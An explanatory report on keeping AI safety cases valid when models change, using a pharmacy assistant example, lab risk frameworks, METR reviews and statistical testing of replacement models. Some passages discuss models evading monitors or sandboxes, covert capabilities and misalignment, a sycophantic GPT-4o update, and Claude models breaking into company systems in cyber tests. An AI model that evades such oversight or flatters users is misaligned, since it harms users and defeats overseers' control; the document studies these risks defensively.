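- Top claim: the app is safe enough to answer customers' questions about medicines.
  - Urgent questions reach a pharmacist. The evidence is the triage model's score on past enquiries that pharmacists had labelled.
  - At most 1% of the answers customers receive are harmful. The evidence is the 300 clean answers, plus a check that the grader's verdicts agree with those of pharmacists.
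  - The filter blocks about 90% of the assistant's harmful answers. The evidence is a test of the filter on harmful answers from this assistant.
  - The assistant can't change a prescription or place an order. The evidence is a review of the app's code and permissions.
- Assumptions: customers ask the kinds of questions that the staff tested, a pharmacist is available to take urgent ones, and the models in use are the ones the chain tested.

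Safety cases often leave out their assumptions. Kelly and McDermid give the example of a buzzer that warns British train drivers of a hazard. The safety argument depends on drivers responding to the buzzer. If it sounds too often, they may learn to cancel it without thinking, and the argument fails even though the equipment works exactly as it did in the tests.

*An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change* (Jaradat, Graydon and Bate, 2014) points out that an assumption can also fail because people use the system in a new setting. If the pharmacy chain extended the app's hours into the night, when no pharmacist is on duty, the triage model would score as well as before, but no one would receive the urgent questions it forwarded.

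### Tracing the effects of a change

Change impact analysis means working out which claims and which evidence a given change affects. Kelly and McDermid's version has five steps:

1. Recognise that something has happened that could make the case invalid.
2. Identify the requirement, evidence or assumption that it challenges.
3. Trace the effects through the argument.
4. Decide how to repair the damage.
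5. Make the repair, starting from the highest damaged claim and working down to the evidence.

In the third step, a problem with a piece of evidence spreads upwards to every claim that relies on it. A problem with an assumption also spreads downwards, because an assumption attached to a claim applies to everything beneath that claim. The pharmacy assumes that it is using the models it tested. This assumption is attached to the top claim, so if it is false, every branch needs attention.

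Tracing shows only what a change might affect. An engineer then has to judge which effects are real. Kelly and McDermid recommend writing down the reasons for each decision that a change has no impact, because otherwise a later reader can't tell whether the engineer judged a branch unaffected or overlooked it.

They illustrate the method with the computer that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. The safety case claims that the computer responds within 5 seconds. An analysis of the code gives a worst case of 2.7 seconds, and the slowest response in tests was 2.4 seconds. Engineers then discover a flaw in the software that performed the analysis. The test result still supports the claim, but the case is weaker, so they correct the software and run the analysis again. If the new worst case is 2.9 seconds, they update that figure and the 5-second claim stands.

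Suppose a provider moves the pharmacy's assistant to a new snapshot. The change challenges the 300 clean answers, and therefore the 1% claim and the top claim above it. The filter's test result no longer applies either, because that test also used the old assistant's answers. But an analyst following the lines of the tree from the 300 answers would not reach the filter. Kelly and McDermid acknowledge that their diagrams omit such links between two pieces of evidence. The chain could fill the gap by listing, beside each test result, every model that contributed to it.

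Kelly and McDermid suggest repairing a damaged argument by weakening the requirement, restricting the context or finding new evidence. For the pharmacy, these would mean accepting a limit above 1%, sending all questions about children to a pharmacist, or testing the new assistant. The chain should be wary of the first option, since it would be raising the limit after learning that it could no longer support the old one.

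A repair can cause further damage. For example, if the chain lowered the filter's threshold to restore its catch rate, the filter would block far more harmless answers. If the app referred all those customers to a pharmacist, urgent questions might have to wait. The chain therefore has to analyse its repair in the same way as the original change.

### Which evidence survives which change

The table applies this method to four events that could affect the assistant, assuming the chain keeps its other models. "Void" means the chain needs a new test, and "check" means someone has to find out whether the old result still applies.

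| Evidence | Retirement and replacement | Alias move | Rerouting | Change around the same weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 clean answers | Void | Void | Void | Check |
| Filter's catch rate | Void | Void | Void | Check |
| Grader's agreement with pharmacists | Check | Check | Check | Check |
| Triage score | Holds | Holds | Holds | Check |
| Review of code and permissions | Check | Holds | Holds | Holds |

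The grader needs checking after every change of assistant because it may miss a new kind of mistake. The last column includes a check of the triage score because a provider may use the same routing and safety classifiers for several models. The permissions need checking after a retirement because the chain's own programmers have to edit the app and might change what the assistant can do at the same time.

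The chain should also record when each result became void. After an alias move or rerouting, results become void on the day of the switch, which may be weeks before anyone notices.

This analysis is manageable for five pieces of evidence but laborious for hundreds. *Safety Case Maintenance*, a systematic review of published methods, found that companies still did this work by hand, at considerable expense and with errors. The proposed automatic methods flagged more parts of a case than a change had affected. Flagging too much is safer than missing an affected part, but engineers who mostly find false flags may begin to dismiss real ones.

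### Building a case that can absorb changes

Kelly and McDermid recommend including a safety margin, which they compare to a car's crumple zone. The pharmacy's case has no margin, because one harmful answer among the 300 would invalidate the 1% claim. If the chain had tested 600 answers, one harmful answer would raise the limit from 0.5% to about 0.8%, and the claim would still hold. Such a margin doesn't help when the assistant itself changes.

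Kelly and McDermid also recommend supporting a claim with several independent kinds of evidence. If the pharmacy's triage model, assistant and filter all come from one provider, their test results may not be independent, because a single retirement notice could invalidate several of them. The review of permissions is more robust because it doesn't depend on any model's behaviour.

### Arguments that a model lacks a dangerous ability

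Safety cases for the most capable models often concern catastrophic harm, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. The simplest argument is that the model isn't able to cause the harm. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) calls this an inability argument and distinguishes it from a control argument, which holds that restrictions around the model would prevent the harm even if the model attempted it.

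An inability argument is fragile because developers usually intend each new model to be more capable than the last. A model's failure at a dangerous task is weak evidence that a more capable successor would also fail. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, Anthropic accepts that an early case about misaligned models may "rely heavily on capability limitations". As the risk becomes harder to rule out, the company expects the case to also draw on support such as monitoring, restrictions on what models can access, and evidence that they aren't inclined to deceive or sabotage.

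In October 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed Anthropic's case that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed a very low risk of sabotage. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that the assessment also covered future models within a stated scope. Readers can use that scope to tell in advance which successors need a new case. METR agreed with the assessment partly because Opus 4's capabilities were limited, so its agreement could not extend automatically to a much stronger model.

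By February 2026, Anthropic had determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research. But Anthropic (2026) wrote on its policy page that ruling out this capability with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgements than it would like.

Part of the difficulty was that the model scored too well on most of the relevant tests for them to reveal its limits. Anthropic's case therefore rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. METR concluded that Anthropic's report didn't adequately support its claim that the risk was very low. An inability argument can thus lose its supporting evidence before anyone shows that the model is dangerous.

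Anthropic published its next assessment in August 2026. A commentary on it, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company's best task-based tests of automated research had saturated. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had crossed the early warning threshold.

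### METR's October 2026 review

The same August assessment, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), also covers misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low". For METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes examined Anthropic's argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

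A more capable successor would therefore undermine METR's main reason for agreeing, even if Anthropic kept every safeguard. METR's review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but METR says that the company removed nothing and that the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than it appeared from outside.

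Anthropic's report divides its argument into numbered claims, so a reader can apply change impact analysis to it. Suppose the company releases a much more capable model:

- The claim that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities needs new evidence, because it concerns what the covered models can do.
- The alignment assessment, in which staff looked for signs of misalignment, also needs repeating.
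- The claim about how Anthropic trained the covered models needs a check. It may hold if the training process has stayed much the same.
- Experience with earlier models remains relevant, but Anthropic lists as a limitation that capabilities and inclinations might change suddenly as models grow.
- Monitoring and sandboxing (running a model in an isolated environment) may still work, but someone has to test whether the new model can evade them.

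### Limits outside the model

Some restrictions hold however capable the model is. If a pharmacy chain's app has no function for changing a prescription, a more capable assistant can't change one through the app either. The chain can keep relying on this part of its safety case after replacing the assistant, as long as its programmers haven't added such a function.

Other restrictions depend partly on the model's limitations. A more capable model might find a weakness in a sandbox, or write code that a human reviewer doesn't recognise as harmful. A control argument that relies on sandboxes or reviewers therefore needs new tests too, though it may still hold after a modest improvement in the model.

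People can also set restrictions up incorrectly. In 2026, Claude models broke into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests because a misconfiguration had connected the tests to the internet. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts that Anthropic sent Congress a letter saying the misconfiguration best explained the incidents, and later walked the letter back. Even if that explanation is right, any safety argument that assumed the tests were isolated would have been wrong, so someone has to check the restrictions as well as the model.

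At the pharmacy, permissions prevent the assistant from ordering the wrong medicine, but a customer can still follow bad advice about a medicine they already have at home.

### Safety cases that update themselves

A developer that releases a new model every few months would struggle to revise a long safety case by hand each time. In 2015, Denney, Pai and Habli used an example from aviation to propose dynamic safety cases, which engineers keep up to date with data from the system in use. *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to the most capable AI models.

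Their proposed system combines two methods from work on self-driving vehicles. The first is a checkable safety argument, in which the developer links claims to information about the current system so that software can find claims that no longer match it. The second is the safety performance indicator, a measurement with a threshold, attached to a particular claim. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, recommends these indicators. When a measurement crosses its threshold, the claim is in doubt and people have to review it.

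The updating is only partly automatic, because software can detect that a claim has lost its support but people still have to decide what to do about it. Cârlan and colleagues demonstrated the approach on a template safety case about models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, not on a company's live system. They also acknowledge that the original argument may be wrong, in which case keeping it up to date wouldn't make the system safe.

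*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) develops the idea further for misuse risk. A hypothetical developer pays experts to try to get past its safeguards and measures how much effort they need. It enters the result into a mathematical model that estimates how many people the safeguards would deter from causing harm. If someone finds an easier way past the safeguards after release, the developer can recalculate the risk without rewriting the whole case.

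The pharmacy could use a much simpler system: a program that reads the model name in each reply and, if the name changes, marks the 300 clean answers and the filter's catch rate as void. This would detect when an alias is moved to a new snapshot, provided the replies include the snapshot's name, but it would miss changes to the system around the same model.

To catch other changes, pharmacists could read 200 randomly chosen answers each week and start a review if they found at least five harmful ones. If exactly 1% of answers are harmful, they will find two a week on average. The Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare events, gives the chance of an unnecessary review in any week:

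P(5 or more) = 1 − e⁻² × (1 + 2 + 2²/2! + 2³/3! + 2⁴/4!) = 1 − 7e⁻² ≈ 5%

If the true rate doubled to 2%, the chance of a review would rise to about 37% a week, and the chain would detect the change in just under three weeks on average.

### Costs and blind spots of indicators

At one minute per answer, this check would take a pharmacist more than three hours a week. That seems manageable for a pharmacy chain, but checking all the indicators in a safety case with 20 of them would take about 67 hours a week. An automated grader could do most of the reading, but the chain would then have to monitor the grader as well.

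More indicators also produce more false alarms. With 20 independent indicators, each with a 5% weekly chance of a false alarm, staff would face about one unnecessary review a week. They might start to dismiss the alarms, as train drivers can learn to cancel a warning buzzer out of habit.

The chain could raise the threshold from five harmful answers to seven. Twenty indicators would then produce a false alarm only about every 11 weeks. But if the rate of harmful answers doubled to 2%, the relevant indicator would take nine weeks on average to show the increase. By then, the assistant would have given about 1,800 harmful answers instead of 900. The chain might do better to keep the lower threshold, read another 200 answers after a first alarm, and start a full review only if the second sample is also bad.

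The most serious objection is that indicators measure only the problems someone has thought of. OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy when it updated GPT-4o in April 2025, so an automatic system built from its existing evaluations would probably have reported no problems. Reviewers should therefore sometimes read the model's answers without a checklist and note anything that seems wrong.

People can also know about a safeguard and still overlook a fault in it. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier and revised its past assessment of one chemical and biological risk. Comparing how many requests each safeguard has checked with how many it should have checked can reveal some failures of this kind within days.

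### When AI companies reassess their models

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a voluntary framework that sets out when they will reassess catastrophic risks. Legal duties can also apply, and the discussion of rules for re-certification covers them. The table compares Anthropic's policy of July 2026 with OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025 version).

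| Company | New models | Changes to existing models |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Separate analysis if a public model is significantly more capable than all those already analysed | Same capability test; later reports describe noteworthy changes to safeguards |
| OpenAI | Every frontier model planned for external release, and internal agents that substantially advance capabilities | Significant changes in how people can use a model, or updates with unexpectedly large gains in capability |
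| Google DeepMind | First external release of a new frontier model | Later versions with meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance |

Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and some internal ones. Each report describes the situation on a date up to 30 days before publication, so a model released just after that date could wait about seven months for its first Risk Report, unless it was capable enough to require a separate analysis. If an internal model poses significantly greater risks than any already analysed, the company allows itself 30 days after recognising this to produce an analysis.

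All three frameworks rely heavily on capability increases to trigger reassessment. This makes sense for catastrophic risks, since a change in tone, such as more flattery, doesn't enable a model to design a weapon. But a model can become less safe without becoming more capable. OpenAI's GPT-4o update would not clearly have met any of their conditions, and neither would a new version that was only easier to jailbreak. OpenAI's framework is the broadest because it also covers changes such as letting customers fine-tune a model or download its weights.

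Words such as "significantly" and "material" leave the companies considerable discretion. A fixed interval is easier for outsiders to check, but it can encourage rushed work. Anthropic once completed an evaluation three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, saying it wanted to avoid hurried, lower-quality testing.

The frameworks also change. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, and in May it revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. In Kelly and McDermid's terms, such a change challenges the requirements of a safety case, even if the model and the evidence stay the same. Someone comparing Anthropic's two 2026 reports needs to check whether a risk changed or only the threshold for it.

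A reassessment doesn't necessarily lead a company to withdraw a model. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do next. In a dispute described by Mowshowitz, Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, objected that the 2026 policy had abandoned Anthropic's unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it couldn't provide enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Under the current policy, Anthropic could publish a new assessment acknowledging that the risk had risen and still keep the model in service.

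## Testing a replacement model

When a provider retires the pharmacy chain's assistant, staff have to test a successor, and under Anthropic's notice periods they have about 60 days. They need to know whether the new version meets the fixed limit of 1% harmful answers and whether it is worse than the old version at anything customers rely on.

### Obstacles to ordinary regression testing

Programmers use regression tests to check new versions of ordinary software. In *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023) named three obstacles to regression testing hosted language models. They tested five GPT-3.5 models, all now old, on labelling online comments and discussions as toxic or non-toxic.

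One obstacle is deciding what counts as a failure. In ordinary software, a single failed test points to a fault, but 10.9% of the models' labels went from right to wrong across the updates, too many for a team to investigate individually. Ma and colleagues recommend grouping related questions and raising an alarm only when a group's score falls by more than a set amount. Grouping matters because losses can be concentrated in one kind of question. On discussions from GitHub, 90% of the lost labels concerned toxic discussions, which made up 42.5% of the total.

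Test results also depend on how the prompt is worded. Ma and colleagues tried four prompts, and 55% of the model updates improved results with some prompts and worsened them with others. A pharmacy that tests a new model only with its old prompt might therefore reject a good model. Finally, a model's answers vary randomly, so a single run of each question is unreliable.

### The order of a full re-test

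Zhou (2026), in *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software*, proposes a sequence of checks for products such as clinical research software. Zhou derived it from published research and experience with one product, so it is a reasoned proposal without measured results. Adapted to the pharmacy, a full re-test has seven steps:

1. Save the old system's answers while it still runs.
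2. Fix a limit for each kind of risk before anyone sees the new version's results.
3. Run both versions on the same questions several times, through the whole app.
4. Have pharmacists check a sample of the answers.
5. Run the new version on copies of real customer questions, without showing customers its answers.
6. Release it to a small share of customers, then to more.
7. Keep a tested fallback ready.

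Staff can't collect the old version's answers once that version is unavailable. Google did not announce its October rerouting in its release notes, so the safest time to save the answers is when the old version passes its original test. Staff should keep the full text as well as the scores so that they can apply a new scoring rule later, as anyone can with the archive of responses that Xu and Wu released.

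### Limits for each kind of risk

Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, suggest writing the limits down as a production contract, a list of measurable rules that a model must meet in a particular application. Testers group their questions by type of risk, and a compatibility gate compares each group's results with the contract. If any group misses its threshold, the team reviews the new version before adopting it, even if the average score is high. In one of their examples, a programming assistant must pass more than 95% of the tests on database code, format its data correctly every time and commit no security violations.

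The evidence for this method is weak. Chishti and colleagues ran 25 prompts by hand on Anthropic's chat website, using seven Claude models and three to five runs per prompt. Tasks with strict formats were the least stable, and Sonnet 4 once wrote JavaScript instead of Python. Sonnet 4 also produced a database function that passed every test one day and failed one of them the next. Chishti and colleagues suggest that Anthropic had changed its servers, but with so few runs, ordinary randomness is just as good an explanation.

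They also acknowledge that they chose their thresholds by intuition. A rule of "no security violations" means little unless it specifies the number of trials, because five clean runs of one prompt are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%.

The pharmacy's contract would need two kinds of limit. An absolute limit, such as "at most 1% of answers are harmful", applies regardless of how the old version performed. A margin is the largest drop in performance from the old version that the chain will accept. *Superiority and non-inferiority*, a paper on clinical trials, argues that the margin should be the smallest difference that experts and patients consider important. Pharmacists should therefore set the margin, and they might accept more unnecessary referrals but almost no increase in wrong doses.

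### Why "no significant difference" is not evidence of safety

Many teams compare two versions with an ordinary significance test, which starts from the assumption that they are equally good. A non-significant result does not show that the new version is as safe as the old one, because a small test rarely gives a significant result even when the versions differ. For example, if the pharmacy asks each version 30 questions, and the old version gives no harmful answers while the new one gives four, the one-sided *p*-value is 0.056. The difference is not significant at the usual 5% level, even though 13% of the new version's answers were harmful.

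A non-inferiority test reverses the starting assumption. It presumes that the new version is worse by at least the margin *δ*, and the chain approves the version only if the data contradict this:

(new rate − old rate) + 1.645 × standard error < *δ*

The left side is the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for the increase in harmful answers. Suppose each version answers 1,830 questions, the old one gives 18 harmful answers and the margin is one percentage point. If the new version gives 20, the upper limit is an increase of 0.66 points, so it passes. If it gives 28, the ordinary test still finds no significant difference (*p* = 0.07), but the upper limit is 1.15 points, so it fails. If the tester collects too little data, a non-inferiority test rejects the new version instead of approving it.

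Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, calculated how much the choice of test affects the chance of approving a worse model. In one example, the new version is 20 points worse than the old one, the tolerated loss is 5 points and the standard error is 10 points. A rule that approves any version unless there is significant evidence that the loss exceeds the tolerated amount would accept it 56% of the time. A non-inferiority test, which requires significant evidence that the loss is within the tolerated amount, would accept it less than 0.1% of the time.

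Small declines can also add up over successive replacements. If the rate of harmful answers starts at 1% and each of three replacements raises it by one percentage point, it will reach 4%, though each replacement could pass a test with a margin slightly above one point. The absolute limit prevents this, as would comparing every new version with the first version's saved answers.

### How many questions the comparison takes

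Suppose the old assistant gives harmful answers 1% of the time and the new one 2%. The chain wants an 80% chance of detecting the increase (80% power), with a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. The usual formula for the number of independent questions per version is:

*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [0.01 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.98] / (0.02 − 0.01)² ≈ 1,830

The first two numbers are the normal distribution values for the 5% significance level and 80% power. The bracket contains the variance of each version's verdicts, and the denominator is the square of the difference. *Clinical Trial Assessment Principles of National Class III Medical Devices in China* gives a similar formula for non-inferiority trials and assumes that the rates are not close to 0% or 100%, so the result is approximate at a rate of 1%.

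With 300 questions per version, the power falls to about 26%, so the chain would miss a doubling of harmful answers about three-quarters of the time. Rarer harms need far larger tests. Detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% takes about 18,500 questions per version.

The chain could instead repeat its original test and require 300 clean answers. This would protect customers, because a version with a 2% rate would almost never pass. But a version with a 1% rate would fail 95% of the time, and one with a 0.5% rate would fail 78% of the time, so a failure would be weak evidence that the new version was worse than the old one.

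A non-inferiority test needs a similar number of questions. The table shows how many the pharmacy would need for an 80% chance of approving a new version that is exactly as good as the old one. The rates and margins are invented.

| Risk | Old rate | Margin | Questions per version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer | 1% | 1 point | 1,220 |
| Answer cut off before the end | 2% | 1 point | 2,420 |
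| Missing warning | 10% | 3 points | 1,240 |
| Unnecessary referral to a pharmacist | 15% | 5 points | 630 |

These figures assume independent questions. If staff again write ten questions about each medicine, with the modest correlation assumed earlier, the design effect of 1.9 raises 1,830 to nearly 3,500. Testers often overlook this problem. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that typical language-model evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. Even at 40%, a test needs nearly three times as many questions as its designers calculated.

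### Asking both versions the same questions

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends giving both versions the same questions and analysing the difference on each one. This reduces the noise, because the variance of a difference is:

Var(new − old) = Var(new) + Var(old) − 2 × Cov(new, old)

The covariance is positive when both versions tend to fail on the same questions. In the example of a rise from 1% to 2%, if the new version also fails on half of the questions that the old one failed, the chain needs about 1,230 questions instead of 1,830. If it fails on all of them, the chain needs about 610. If the failures are unrelated, pairing does not reduce the number of questions needed.

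Pairing also makes better use of the data in the earlier example, where, out of 300 answers, the new version gained the right warnings in 21 and lost them in 12. The improvement of 3 points is not statistically significant, but the one-sided confidence limit is a loss of only 0.1 points, so the new version would pass a non-inferiority test with a margin of one point. Pharmacists should still read the 12 lost answers, because the test measures only the average change.

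### Why repeating a question does not replace a new one

Staff might hope to reach 3,000 trials by asking each of the original 300 questions ten times. Miller shows why this is worth much less than 3,000 different questions. With *n* questions and *K* answers to each, the variance of the average is:

Var = [Var(*x*) + average *σ*² / *K*] / *n*

Here *x* is the probability that a given question gets a harmful answer, and *σ*² is the variance in the answers to that question. Repeating each question shrinks only the second term. The first term comes from the choice of questions, so reducing it requires a larger set of questions.

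Suppose 2% of customers' questions get a harmful answer half the time and the rest never do, so the overall rate is 1%. Var(*x*) is then 0.0049 and the average *σ*² is 0.0050. Ten answers to each of the 300 questions give about as much information as single answers to 550 questions, and even unlimited answers to each would give only as much as single answers to about 600.

Repeating a question is more useful for the few questions where even a rare failure would be serious. If a new version answers a question about a child's overdose harmfully 5% of the time, asking it 59 times gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful answer. The chain would need about 110 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a statistically significant difference if the rate of harmful answers to one question rose from zero to 6%.

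### Testing many categories at once

If the pharmacy divides its questions into 20 risk categories and tests each for a significant increase in harm at the 5% level, it will probably get a false alarm. When nothing has changed and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each category then needs a *p*-value below 0.25%, and the overall chance of a false alarm returns to about 5%. Holm's method is slightly less strict and gives the same protection. It compares the smallest *p*-value with 5%/20, the next with 5%/19 and so on, stopping at the first that is not below its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of alarms that are false. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, can apply Holm's method or Benjamini–Hochberg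 to every comparison, including those a user might prefer not to report.

Correction makes real problems harder to detect. At the 0.25% significance level, detecting a rise from 1% to 2% with the same power takes about 3,930 questions per version in each category, more than twice as many as without the correction.

If the chain approves any version that shows no statistically significant harm, correcting for multiple tests also makes the approval less safe. Zhang and colleagues simulated an update whose loss in one category slightly exceeded the tolerated limit. This rule accepted the update 92.7% of the time when the test covered one category, and 99.7% of the time when it covered 32 categories with a correction. A non-inferiority test in every category accepted it only 2.6% of the time.

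The pharmacy doesn't need to correct for multiple tests if a new version must pass a non-inferiority test in every category. A version that is unsafe in one category can get through only if it passes that category's test by mistake, which happens at most 5% of the time. But good versions also fail more often. If a good version has an 80% chance of passing in each of 20 independent categories, it will pass them all about 1% of the time. Raising its chance of passing them all to 80%, at the margins set for harmful answers, would take about 3,060 questions per category, or 61,000 in total. The pharmacy would do better to define three or four categories with strict margins and treat failures in the rest as warnings for staff to investigate.

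Zhang and colleagues saw the same difficulty in an experiment with small models that recognise handwritten digits. They had only 35 to 37 test images for each digit, and their test rejected every proposed update, including some with a better average score.

Repeated testing also makes it more likely that an unsafe version passes by luck. Suppose a new version fails, and staff change its prompt and test it again on the same questions. If each attempt has at most a 5% chance of passing when it isn't safe enough, and the results are independent, the chance that at least one of five unsafe attempts passes is up to 23%. Staff should therefore try out prompts on one set of questions and keep a fresh set for the final test.

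### Verint's migration framework

Pharmacists can't read thousands of answers for every update, so an automated grader has to score most of them. Verint, which sells customer-service software, had to replace Claude 3 Haiku in a service that uses companies' documents to answer questions. The service handles 5.3 million chats a month in six regions. In *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026) describe how Verint chose the replacement and used human judgments to correct its grader's scores.

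Verint first removed models that failed its checks on privacy, cost and regional availability, then those that couldn't keep to the required output format. It compared the rest with Claude 3 Haiku on correctness, how often they answered "I don't know", speed and style. The main comparison used 200 public questions and 51 questions about customer-service documents.

To measure the grader's accuracy, three people judged a sample of answers without seeing its verdicts. On the customer-service documents, the best grader accepted 90% of the correct answers but also 38% of the incorrect ones. The sample contained only 14 incorrect answers, so the second figure could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 58%.

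Casey and colleagues used a Bayesian method to account for this uncertainty when comparing the two models. The method repeatedly draws plausible error rates for the grader and calculates how likely each answer is to be correct, given the grader's verdict. It then compares the two models' averages. The table shows the estimated change in correctness relative to Claude 3 Haiku, in percentage points, with 90% intervals.

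| Candidate | Customer-service documents | Public questions | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | +9.8 (4.2 to 16.2) | +6.4 (2.7 to 10.3) | Main replacement |
| Nova 2 Lite | +4.9 (0.2 to 10.1) | +4.8 (0.7 to 9.0) | Used for processing files |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +9.9 (4.6 to 15.8) | +7.2 (3.0 to 11.7) | Rejected as too slow |
| Gemma 3 27B | +0.6 (−4.8 to 6.0) | +3.4 (−0.7 to 7.6) | Rejected |
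| Nova Micro | −9.3 (−15.9 to −3.6) | −1.3 (−5.6 to 3.0) | Rejected |

Verint rejected Gemma because the results did not show with confidence that it was better than the old model. Gemma would have passed a non-inferiority test with a five-point margin. Both rules are defensible, but they lead to different decisions here, so a team should choose its rule before seeing the results.

The calculation has a weakness that matters more for safety than it did for Verint. It treats each answer as equally likely to be right or wrong before the grader's verdict, although 40 of the 54 hand-checked answers behind the grader's error rates on those documents were correct. This makes differences between models look smaller. With the grader's average error rates, a true fall of 10 points in correctness would appear as a fall of about 3. The order of the candidates should survive, but a chain that used this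 method with a small margin could approve a much worse model. A standard correction avoids the assumption:

true rate = (share accepted − share of incorrect answers accepted) / (share of correct answers accepted − share of incorrect answers accepted)

The grader accepted 81.9% of Qwen3-32B's answers about the customer-service documents. This formula gives an estimated true rate of about 84%, while Casey and colleagues' method gives 61%.

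Verint tested correctness in English and used wrong answers as a stand-in for harm. Harmful answers are rarer than wrong ones, so a grader for harm is harder to check. Casey and colleagues had to drop a third set of questions because the hand-checked sample contained too few wrong answers. The pharmacy could have pharmacists write some harmful answers to test how many the grader catches, although these may be easier to recognise than a model's own mistakes.

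Pharmacists should also read every answer that the grader flags. If it catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, they would read fewer than 100 of the 3,660 answers in the full comparison. They should also read a random sample of the accepted answers. If all 300 answers in a sample are harmless, the rate of harmful answers among those accepted is probably no higher than about 1%. At least two people should judge each difficult case, since one of Verint's three assessors misread a text about a limit on state benefits and marked a wrong answer as correct.

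Casey and colleagues also rewrote the prompt for Nova 2 Lite, both by hand and with two automated tools. None of the rewrites was clearly better overall, and one lowered correctness on the public questions by about 3 points. Verint's old prompt transferred better than Ma and colleagues' results with older models would suggest.

### Copied traffic and staged release

Test questions may miss things that customers ask, so the pharmacy chain could also run a shadow deployment, in which the app sends each real question to both versions but shows the customer only the old version's answer. In one week the chain could compare 10,000 pairs of answers, and pharmacists could focus on those where one version referred the customer and the other did not. The chain would have to finish the trial before the old model is retired, and it may need permission to send health questions to a new provider. The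 trial also can't show how customers respond to the new version, because their follow-up questions are based on the old version's answers.

A staged release fills that gap at some risk to customers. Suppose 5% of customers get the new version for a week and pharmacists read all 500 answers, which takes about eight hours. The chain decides in advance to stop the release if they find ten or more harmful answers. If the true rate of harmful answers is 1%, the chain will stop unnecessarily about 3% of the time. It will stop about 54% of the time if the rate is 2% and almost always if it is 5%, so the first stage protects against serious faults but often misses small ones.

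Zhang and colleagues' procedure returns to the old version whenever a new one fails, but a customer can't do this if the old model has been retired. The pharmacy chain could instead switch to another model that has passed the same tests, or send the riskiest questions to pharmacists until staff fix the problem. If a provider reroutes requests without notice, every customer gets the new version at once, so the chain needs to test its fallback beforehand.

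### Which tests the chain can skip

Developers of large software projects save time with regression test selection, running only the tests that depend on the code they changed. If a programmer edits the code that calculates postage, a tool can trace which other parts use it and skip unrelated tests, such as those for logging in. If the tracing finds every dependency, the skipped tests would have given the same results as before.

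The method still works for the parts of the pharmacy's app that run separately. If the chain replaces only the filter, staff can run the new filter on saved answers without running the assistant.

However, nobody can trace which of a language model's answers depend on which weights. A change made for one purpose can affect something else. Abbassi, Da Silva and Nikanjam (2025) found in *ReCatcher* that fine-tuning on datasets that mixed programming languages increased syntax errors in models' Python code by up to 12%. Staff also can't safely skip questions that the old version always answered well. In Ma and colleagues' study, 64% of the lost labels came from cases where the model had been completely consistent over 20 runs.

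In *CASPER*, Muse, Briand and colleagues (2026) tried to predict where problems would appear after a system changed. They divided 500 software bugs into groups of about ten, ran a few from each group on the changed system, and ranked the groups by how likely the system was to have got worse on them. They scored each ranking by how early it placed the groups where performance had dropped. For a switch between model families, random order scored 0.447, while their method scored 0.481 with one bug per group and 0.610 with four, which is about 40% of the set. The method is useful for deciding which tests to run first, but too weak to justify leaving any out.

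Their results also suggest that a small edit can have wide effects. Revising the prompt, mainly its instructions for submitting finished work, reduced the share of bugs solved from 56.4% to 50.6%. Performance fell in 28 of 52 groups, compared with 13 when they replaced the model. Some of the 28 declines may be due to chance, since one extra failure in a group counted as a decline. Even so, the pharmacy should run its full set of questions after editing the assistant's prompt.

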